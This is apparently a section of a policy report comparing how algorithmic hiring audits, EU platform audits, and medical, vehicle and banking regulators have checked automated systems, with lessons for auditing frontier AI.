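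Auditors found it harder to get the data than to do the calculations. Employers are responsible for the audit, but vendors often hold the data, and they worried about releasing sensitive or proprietary information. One auditor said the rules included so little about sampling that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that they would never do this. Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed its applicants were half men and half women because the US population is. City rules forbid guessing applicants' demographics this way. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that auditors may exclude some time periods from the data as long as they disclose it.

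These accounts come from a small group, recruited through 42 invitations, and some auditors with published audits declined to take part. But people who sell audits have little reason to exaggerate how easy audits are to rig.

### How many employers posted audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes a study in which 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The searches and a follow-up survey of employers yielded audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

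Those numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have put the report where the students didn't find it, sent its notices to candidates by email, or paid for an audit and chosen not to post it. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell which explanation fits a given employer. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in the city.

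The employers in the sample were mostly ones that hire Cornell graduates, so the picture may be different for warehouses or restaurants.

There are signs that employers withhold unfavorable audit results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers are hiding results, but employers have a clear incentive to do so, because a discrimination case could cost them much more than a fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

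### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations, some of them vendors. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had audits they could find. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

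This is compatible with nine in 386, though it sounds much worse. The reports that Wright and colleagues examined had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently has a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of all reports that long will contain at least one that low. A law with a pass mark would therefore have to specify whether a single low ratio fails the tool.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and sometimes these outnumbered the applicants who had. Suppose the hospital's tool passes 120 of 200 men and 110 of 200 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.92, which looks fine, but another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, women's selection rate would be 110 out of 300, or 37%, and the ratio would be 0.61. If the tool passed them all, the ratio would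 be 1.17. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that this assumption is extreme, and when they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%.

Some audits did not use data from real applicants. The rules allow "test data" when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. One auditor gave imaginary applicants random scores, which will produce ratios near 1 whatever the tool does. The rules also let employers pool their data, so the hospital could post an audit based almost entirely on other employers' applicants, even if the hospital used a different cut-off score from theirs.

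Auditors didn't agree on how to calculate the ratios. Under the city's definition, no ratio can exceed 1, because the most selected group's rate is always the denominator. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio exceeded 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. If auditors can't calculate a simple ratio consistently, they are unlikely to agree on something like "adequate safeguards" without much more detailed instructions.

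### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law in its first two years. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, summarises the review. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells the audits the law requires and produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found.

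DCWP had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. One company may account for several potential violations, so the count doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. But the gap is too large to attribute to differences of judgement. DCWP didn't use its workbook for such reviews or ask the city's technology office for help, though it could have done both.

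The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had posted audits, so even a perfect review would have missed every employer that used a tool without posting an audit.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline by calling to complain, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Applicants would also have to suspect that software had rejected them, which is hard when the employer hasn't told them it uses any. The Comptroller's office concluded that DCWP had the power to investigate without a complaint but rarely used it, although Wright and colleagues had thought it had no such power.

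DCWP replied that it had limited resources and that there was no evidence of widespread violations. The second point is weak, because an agency that hardly looks for violations won't have much evidence of them. DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations in the review.

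### New leadership in 2026

DCWP made those refusals shortly before it got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. It names pricing, subscriptions and AI-related practices as the main targets, so investigators will have to divide their time between hiring tools and "junk fees".

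The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine wants to regulate AI mainly by enforcing laws the city already has. That should help Local Law 144 more than most laws, since weak enforcement has been part of its problem. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, but the study won't add a pass mark to Local Law 144's audits or change who decides whether the law covers a tool.

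### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must deal with reports of illegal content, keep a public archive of advertisements, explain how they recommend posts, and assess and reduce risks to society. The European Commission designates the services by name, and a company that disagrees can challenge its designation in court but can't exempt itself.

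Article 37 makes each of these services pay for an independent audit at least once a year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance". This is the higher of the two levels accountants use. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the three opinions the auditor can give: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". With either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has a month to explain what it will do, or why it won't follow a recommendation.

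The EU's independence rules are much more detailed than New York's. An auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after. It may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. It must also have proven expertise and follow a code of professional ethics. These rules still leave room for commercial pressure. An accountancy firm can sell tax advice to a platform it audits, and the ten-year limit is much longer than the three years Gujarat allowed its pollution auditors.

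Large accountancy firms do much of the platform auditing. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) names EY as the auditor of Facebook and Instagram and KPMG as the auditor of TikTok. Google says EY also carried out the second audit of Google's five designated services, which include YouTube and Google Search.

### Two rounds of opinions

The first two rounds of reports came out in late 2024 and late 2025, and the third is due late this year. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the overall opinions, and KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* (2026) gives the shares for individual duties.

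| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Negative | 18 reports with negative conclusions | 19 negative overall opinions |
| Better than negative | Wikipedia | Stripchat (positive), Snapchat (positive with comments) |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

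KPMG lists Facebook and Instagram separately in the second round, so the overall opinions don't add up to 23. KPMG also notes that Temu and XNXX, which the Commission designated in mid-2024, had published no report by December 2025. They may have had a later deadline because they were designated later.

Auditors were satisfied on most duties but still gave nearly every platform a negative overall opinion, because one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If an auditor judges 30 duties separately and each has an 11% chance of a negative conclusion, about 97% of platforms will get at least one. At 6%, about 84% still will. The overall opinion can't distinguish a platform that missed one deadline from one that ignored the law, so anyone comparing platforms has to read the conclusions duty by duty. This is slow work, since Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes*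 puts the first round at almost 3,000 pages.

Negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%, possibly because the platforms fixed problems, auditors became more lenient, or the four newly audited services found the audits easier to pass. KPMG, which audits one of the platforms, calls the change a steady improvement.

### Missing benchmarks

Many of the Act's duties use words such as "reasonable" or "effective", which auditors have to turn into something testable. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes reports in which the platform had defined its own benchmarks for compliance. In Brown's account, auditors had to write their own criteria for how algorithms behaved. Both probably happened. Deloitte found that platforms had interpreted the Act's terms in different ways. A platform that defines "promptly" as within a week and meets that target can get a better audit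 result than a rival that aimed for a day and took two.

Auditors have also read the same duty differently. The Act requires platforms to let users declare that a post is advertising, as when an influencer is paid to praise a product. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares the audit reports of eight platforms on this duty. The auditors seemed to disagree about what it required, and some tested it much more rigorously than others, but they found all eight platforms compliant. A reader therefore can't treat "positive" from one auditor as equal to "positive" from another. The comparison isn't a strict test of whether two auditors would judge the same facts alike, because the platforms' tools also differ.

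Platforms must publish figures on the content they remove, and people outside the companies have often questioned whether those figures are accurate and complete. An auditor who confirms only that the figures were published on time has skipped the harder task of checking whether they are true. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined how the auditors of 19 services verified this kind of information and found significant problems.

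### The Commission's cases and X's change of auditor

The Commission also investigates platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The audits offer little basis for judging whether its investigations found breaches that the auditors had missed. In the first round, some reports contained a disclaimer of opinion, meaning the auditor declined to reach a conclusion, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* (2025). In the second, KPMG says, Commission investigations still constrained the overall conclusions. Auditors have an understandable reason to stay out of open investigations, but if they do this routinely, the public gets no independent opinion on the duties that the regulator is most worried about.

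Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, made findings against X on duties that the Commission was already investigating. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. The Commission had opened its case in 2023, before FTI reported, so FTI did not alert it to the problems, but FTI had not overlooked them either.

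By then X had replaced FTI with BDO. Albert thinks X should have followed FTI's recommendations instead. Companies change auditors for many reasons, and one case can't establish that X dropped FTI because of its criticism. X also seems to have received a negative opinion after the change, since only Stripchat and Snapchat did better than negative that year. Still, other auditors will have noticed that the most critical firm of the first round lost its client, and nothing in Article 37 prevents a company from dropping an auditor for being critical.

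### Scope, criteria and enforcement in frontier audits

The two laws differ most in who decides which companies need an audit. New York leaves this to employers, so nobody can say how many of them broke the law. In the EU the Commission decides, and 23 of the 25 services it designated in 2023 and 2024 had published a report by December 2025. A law on frontier AI should therefore name the developers it covers or define them by something outsiders can check. The White House accord lists six companies, but each can still influence which models and projects its auditor examines. Outsiders would find it as hard to notice a developer keeping an internal research model out of the audit as an employer declaring its hiring tool out of scope.

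Criteria are a harder problem. New York tells auditors what to measure but sets no pass mark, while the EU requires a verdict even though there are no agreed measures to base it on. A frontier standard needs agreed measures and a pass mark, but a pass mark would give companies more reason to pick favourable data. Employers already seem to withhold audits with impact ratios below 0.8, although Local Law 144 doesn't penalise a low ratio. In Gujarat, where there was a legal limit, auditors reported many pollution readings just under it. Whoever sets a pass mark should therefore also stop the audited company from choosing the data.

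Someone must then be able to tell a good audit from a bad one. DCWP had reports from 32 companies and missed nearly everything the Comptroller's staff found, even though these audits consist mostly of simple division. An agency that received reports on frontier developers would need staff who could rerun some of the tests.

Neither law offers much evidence on whether auditors can find a dangerous ability or a hidden flaw in a model. A hiring audit uses records of past decisions to measure bias across thousands of applicants, whereas a thief needs to steal a model's weights only once. The Digital Services Act is a closer comparison because its auditors examine a whole company every year. But Deloitte found that platforms did best in the first round on duties such as having a point of contact and a compliance function, and a frontier developer could do well on those while its models were unsafe.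 Neither law requires auditors to be licensed or accredited, so the results can't show whether certified auditors would have done better. Each law also took effect for everyone it covers at about the same time, so there is no control group like the one in Gujarat to show whether the audits made hiring fairer or platforms safer.

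## The record of sector regulators in medicine, road vehicles and banking

New York's consumer protection agency was new to algorithms when it began enforcing the hiring law, but some sector regulators have decades of practice. The oldest entry on the list of AI medical devices kept by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dates from 1995, and American bank supervisors issued guidance on examining credit scoring models in 1997. The FDA reviews AI devices before companies can sell them, the American road safety agency mostly waits for reports of problems, and bank supervisors examine how banks check their own models.

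### How an AI device reaches the American market

The FDA's authority over software depends on the purpose its maker intends for it. Medical devices have three main routes to market. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and normally requires clinical trials. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. 510(k) clearance requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.

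The seller of the chest-scan tool would probably use the 510(k) route. The seller would pick a similar tool that the FDA had already cleared, then show that both have the same purpose and that any technical differences don't make the new tool less safe or effective. This usually means running the software on stored scans whose correct readings experts have agreed on. The seller would not have to show that patients live longer when their doctors use the tool.

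FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that 1,195 of 1,247 devices (96%) came through 510(k) clearance. The route is quick and makes sense when a product is a small variation on an older one. But the older product may itself have reached the market by comparison with something older still. If reviewers accepted a one-percentage-point drop in tumour detection each time, after five such steps the newest tool would miss five more tumours in every hundred than the first.

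De Novo applications can involve much better evidence. In 2018 the FDA authorised software, now called LumineticsCore, that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a specialist. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where it detected about 87% of those with the damage and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. Later products can use a device authorised this way as their point of comparison.

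### What the count of devices leaves out

The FDA's list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The list is incomplete because the FDA finds AI devices mainly through public summaries and product classifications. Most of the entries are narrow tools. In *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (2025), Singh, Bapna and colleagues reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that the most common use was quantitative image analysis, such as measuring a structure in a scan.

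Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence behind a clearance. *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* (Carey) reports that when the FDA added 211 devices to the list in July 2025, it published summaries but left out most of what the companies had submitted. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) looked for published clinical validation of 521 authorised devices. It found none for 226 of them (43%) and randomised trials for only 22. The makers of some of the 226 devices may have given the FDA good data that nobody published, but hospitals can't use unpublished data to choose between tools.

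Recalls give some idea of what goes wrong after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) reports that 60 of 950 AI-enabled medical devices, about 6%, had been recalled at least once. There were 182 recalls, mostly for errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of them came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had never been through a clinical trial. This suggests that trials might have caught the faults, but it doesn't show that they would have, since most of the devices that weren't recalled hadn't been through a trial either.

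A recall also requires somebody to notice the fault. If the chest-scan tool misses a tumour, the doctor may miss it too, and nobody will link a diagnosis two years later to the software. A recall rate of 6% therefore covers only detected faults, and the tools that hospitals watch least closely may look the safest. Makers start nearly all recalls themselves. The FDA can order one only where there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.

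### Change plans approved in advance

A maker that significantly changes a cleared device normally needs a new clearance, which is awkward for software that improves with more data. In December 2022 Congress let makers submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan lists the expected changes, describes how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new clearance.

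Suppose the chest-scan tool finds 92% of tumours on a fixed set of test scans. The seller's plan might allow retraining on images from new brands of scanner, provided that the new version still finds at least 92% and raises no more false alarms than the old one. Under the plan, the seller could not release a version that found 90%. It also could not release a version for children, because the plan doesn't mention them.

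This is a practical way to decide when an audit finding expires, and AI audit standards could copy it. But it depends on the seller controlling the changes. If the tool runs on a general-purpose model that the developer updates without warning, the seller can't test the new version first. The seller would need a contract that keeps the old version running until the tests are finished.

### Generative AI and decision support

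As of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. This is probably right, but the FDA itself has had trouble telling which devices use them. The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* describes plans to identify devices with language-model functions in a future update and encourages companies to mention such functions in their summaries.

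Doctors can still use language models at work, because not all medical software is a device. Since 2016 the law has excluded some software that supports a health professional's decisions, as long as the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly can't qualify. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of these rules, saying it did not intend to enforce device requirements against software that otherwise qualifies but gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. In earlier guidance, the FDA had expected such software to offer a list of options.

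The exclusion makes sense for software that looks up a drug dose in a reference table, but it is harder to defend for a language model. A model's fluent explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and a busy doctor may accept the explanation anyway.

The FDA did not catch a well-known fault in software that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The agency had not reviewed the software, which came from Epic, a medical records company. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital. Although the software raised alerts for 18% of all patients, it missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. A review before sale might have caught this, because the test needed only old hospital records.

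### Cars certified by their makers

American carmakers don't need the government's approval before they sell a car. They certify that it meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can check afterwards. None of those standards tests whether software drives well.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with its Cybercab, which has no fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified the car itself, and the first Cybercabs were already on the road when NHTSA opened an inquiry into the certification the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the inquiry covers the data behind the certification and how far Tesla had relied on a judgment that some standards did not apply.

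### The crash reporting order

NHTSA does not approve driving software in advance, so it relies heavily on learning about crashes quickly. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021, requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver assistance. Automated driving systems, such as Waymo's robotaxis, need no driver, while the driver assistance covered by the order can steer and control speed as a person supervises, as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) does. Companies must report the more serious crashes within five days of learning about them, and other crashes of automated driving systems every month.

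The order can work as intended. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, and the agency opened an investigation.

Tesla's reports have been less reliable. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of crash reports that Tesla had sent late, some of them in a single batch. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three further deaths in crashes where Tesla's software was reportedly on, and say that redactions in the federal records raise questions about what the public can learn from them.

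NHTSA also narrowed the order in 2025. According to Consumer Reports, companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a car had to be towed away. They must still report it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the car hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. NHTSA says the changes reduce burdens and let it collect useful information more efficiently. That may be true for minor collisions, but they can have the same causes as fatal ones, and because they are more common, they reveal a pattern sooner.

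The biggest gap is that the order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. A company with 50 crashes may be safer than one with 10 if its cars drive ten times as far. Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA in June that Tesla had used misleading statistics to promote FSD, and said this exposed gaps in the agency's data. In July the agency asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, as part of an investigation that was then more than 20 months old.

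### The investigation of Tesla's cameras

NHTSA usually investigates a suspected defect in two stages. In a preliminary evaluation, it collects reports and questions the company. If it still has concerns, it moves to an engineering analysis. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes this second stage as required before the agency can seek a recall. Most recalls are voluntary, because a company that refuses can make NHTSA go through a formal process to order one, and can then challenge the order in court.

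NHTSA opened the Tesla investigation in October 2024, after four crashes reported under the order in which FSD was on and visibility was poor. FSD relies on cameras alone, and sun glare, fog or dust can obscure their view. The software is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. In those it had reviewed, the software gave no warning of impaired camera visibility until immediately before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

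Tesla had started work on an improvement on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. The agency also thought gaps in Tesla's data might have hidden other crashes.

In March NHTSA moved to the engineering analysis, which covers 3.2 million cars. In July it sent *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), demanding test results, videos of the crashes and everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had begun dropping radar from its cars in 2021. An outside auditor would not normally have the power to demand internal documents by name. But NHTSA took 17 months to complete the first stage, long enough for Tesla to change the software in its cars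 many times.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In September 2025 some of Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the problem to a change in how the software predicts what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, the software wrongly classified some cars as blocking the school bus, so they moved on to let it pass.

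| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the new software across most of its fleet |
| 22 September | First known incident |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a stopped school bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

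The crash reporting order did not reveal that Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses, because none of the cars had hit anyone. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) says the agency acted on a media report. The Austin school district was able to document 19 violations because its buses carry cameras that film passing cars. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and that Waymo declined.

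The January incident had a different cause from the one Waymo's recall had addressed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes how the empty car stopped correctly and asked a remote human assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

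Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. This does not by itself show that the fix failed, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months beforehand. If the count covers six school months after the fix and half of the incidents fell in them, the monthly rate dropped by two thirds. If 90% did, the rate tripled. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer, because the total is withheld from the public filing, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

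### What a recall means for software

In an ordinary recall, the carmaker writes to owners, who take their cars to a dealer. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it had no other owners to notify when it filed the school bus recall. It had updated every affected car 23 days earlier without taking any off the road.

The recall was still useful because Waymo had to describe the defect, its cause and the remedy in a public document, which gave NHTSA a specific promise that it could check a year later. If Waymo had installed the update without a recall, outsiders would have learned much less about what went wrong.

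Recalls are weaker when there is no fix yet. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because they might drive past closed ramps into freeway construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they might enter closed freeway lanes, and it was still working on the remedy (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

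By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, had barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo responded by stopping freeway trips across the country, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so California acted before anyone was hurt. A state that issues permits can restrict them at once, while NHTSA first has to gather evidence of a defect.

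None of this means that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo says they cause far fewer injuries, and a human driver's mistake, such as misreading a lane closure, doesn't lead to a recall. But a software fault affects the whole fleet at once, so it matters how quickly somebody can make the company stop.

### Model risk guidance for banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, spot money laundering and estimate how much they could lose. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing the risk that such models are wrong. On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

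Both versions centre on "effective challenge", which means that competent, objective people look for flaws in a model and can get it changed. They need expertise, enough independence, and enough standing in the bank that others will listen. An expert analyst who tells the head of lending that a model is broken, but is ignored, has not provided effective challenge.

Validation is the formal version of this. The validators examine whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense, then compare its predictions with what happened. Somebody also keeps monitoring the model as customers and markets change. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 1,000 borrowers will default. If 35 default instead of 20, the model is probably wrong, because a correct model would see 35 or more defaults less than 0.2% of the time. That calculation assumes that borrowers default independently, which they don't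 in a recession, so the validators would then have to work out whether the extra defaults came from a flaw in the model or from the economy.

The 2011 guidance said that banks should generally have each model validated by people who neither developed nor used it, and should review each model at least once a year. The new guidance lets the timing of reviews depend on circumstances and says the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. It also accepts that a bank may urgently need a model before validation is finished, and says the bank should then consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

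The guidance has little legal force. It states that it contains no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies want banks to focus on the models that matter most, and treating every spreadsheet as high-risk does waste time. But an examiner who finds a sloppy validation has less basis for objecting to it until it has become an unsafe practice.

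### Generative AI from outside suppliers

A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It says only that a bank's general risk management should determine the right controls for them. Federal guidance is therefore more specific for a traditional credit scorecard than for a language model that drafts replies to a bank's customers. KPMG (2026) noted in April that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

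Under the guidance, banks should learn about the design, training data and performance of other models from outside suppliers, and keep checking the results. The guidance includes the caveat that suppliers may keep their code, data and methods secret. A bank could apply the same approach to a rented language model, but it would usually have only black-box access, with the limits already described. Separate guidance from 2023 covers managing outside suppliers in general. Federal law also lets supervisors examine some services that suppliers perform for banks, though this power was designed for companies that process payments and accounts.

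### A bank model that nobody stopped

The results of bank supervision are hard to judge because examiners' findings are confidential. The public mostly hears about failures, such as the one at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when SR 11-7 had been in force for less than a year. The bank's own reviewers had approved a new model for estimating how much one of its trading units could lose. When the bank introduced the model, the estimate fell by about half, partly because a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average.

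The unit went on to lose more than $6 billion. In 2013, a Senate investigation criticised the OCC for not questioning the falling risk estimate in reports it had received. Supervisors later fined the bank and made it tighten its controls. This is only one case, and it is famous because it went so badly, but effective challenge failed both inside the bank and at the regulator. In either place, asking why the risk estimate had halved might have been enough.

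### The three regulators compared

| | Medicine (FDA) | Road vehicles (NHTSA) | Banking supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Yes, mostly by comparison with an older device | No; the maker certifies its own vehicles | Generally no; the bank validates its own models |
| Monitoring afterwards | Reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths | Crash reports, complaints and news stories | Examinations, with confidential findings |
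| Power to withdraw | Can order a recall if serious harm is likely | Can order a recall after an investigation; states can restrict permits | Can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice |
| Reach over the maker of a general-purpose model | Mostly through the device seller | Possible if the model counts as vehicle equipment | Mostly through the bank |

The FDA has the strongest check before use. Such a check might have caught the faults in Epic's sepsis software, but a single review before launch would not have stopped Waymo's school bus problem, which was introduced in an update. Advance approval therefore also needs something like the FDA's change plans. Even then it can still fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

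NHTSA has the best public record of faults found and corrected, partly because a car passing a school bus is easy to film. A wrongly rejected loan or a missed tumour leaves no such evidence, so banking and medicine may have as many faults but fewer visible corrections. Two of the most useful interventions against Waymo came from a school district that had cameras and a state agency that issues permits, and a country that relied only on national sector regulators would lose both.

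All three regulators have much less power over a company that supplies a general-purpose model to another company. The FDA's quality rules apply to the maker of the finished device but not to the makers of its components, and a bank supervisor would mostly have to work through the bank. NHTSA might have more power over suppliers, because Waymo's recall treated the driving software as vehicle equipment, and the law covers equipment makers. But Waymo both writes the software and owns the cars, so the recall doesn't show what would happen if a carmaker used an AI developer's model.

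A modest improvement would be to require every incident report in these sectors to name the underlying model and version. A central office would need this information to spot a shared fault. Waymo's recall report already identifies the faulty software by release date, so companies can keep records this precise.

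## Surveys and interviews with auditors and regulators

An incident report that names the underlying model is useful only to a regulator whose staff understand models. Researchers and parliamentary committees have mostly relied on asking regulators and auditors whether they have the right staff. Respondents describe problems that published audits seldom mention, but they often stand to gain from more audits or bigger budgets.

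### A survey of the audit field before ChatGPT

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing. They surveyed contacts at all the organisations, got 152 responses, and interviewed leading figures in the field. Only 56 of the 152 respondents had taken part in an audit. Most of the others were researchers or advocates. Three respondents were regulators, and 90 were in the United States. The paper came out some months before ChatGPT, when auditors were examining products such as hiring and credit software, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

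Just 7% of the auditors surveyed at the time used a standardised framework and set of tools. Most respondents thought audit results should be public, at least in part, but when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, only four linked to any results. Several said confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from doing so.

The respondents agreed that the law should require audits but not on how.

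| Proposal | Support | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Require audits by law | 95% | 53% for high-stakes systems only, 42% for all |
| Require disclosure of results | 82% | 42% wanted the full code, methods and outcomes, 39% only key metrics |
| Have several agencies oversee audits, each in its own field | 73% | |
| Define in law what an audit involves | 47% | The other 53% preferred standards and guidelines |

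People who work on audits were likely to favour compulsory ones, and the companies that would have to pay for them might have answered very differently. More interestingly, most people in the audit field wanted sector regulators to oversee audits rather than serve as an alternative to them (third row).

Respondents ranked accrediting auditors and certifying AI systems near the bottom of 13 possible reforms. This is weak evidence of opposition, because something has to rank last and accreditation is less urgent when no law requires an audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommended a formal system for evaluating auditors, possibly including accreditation.

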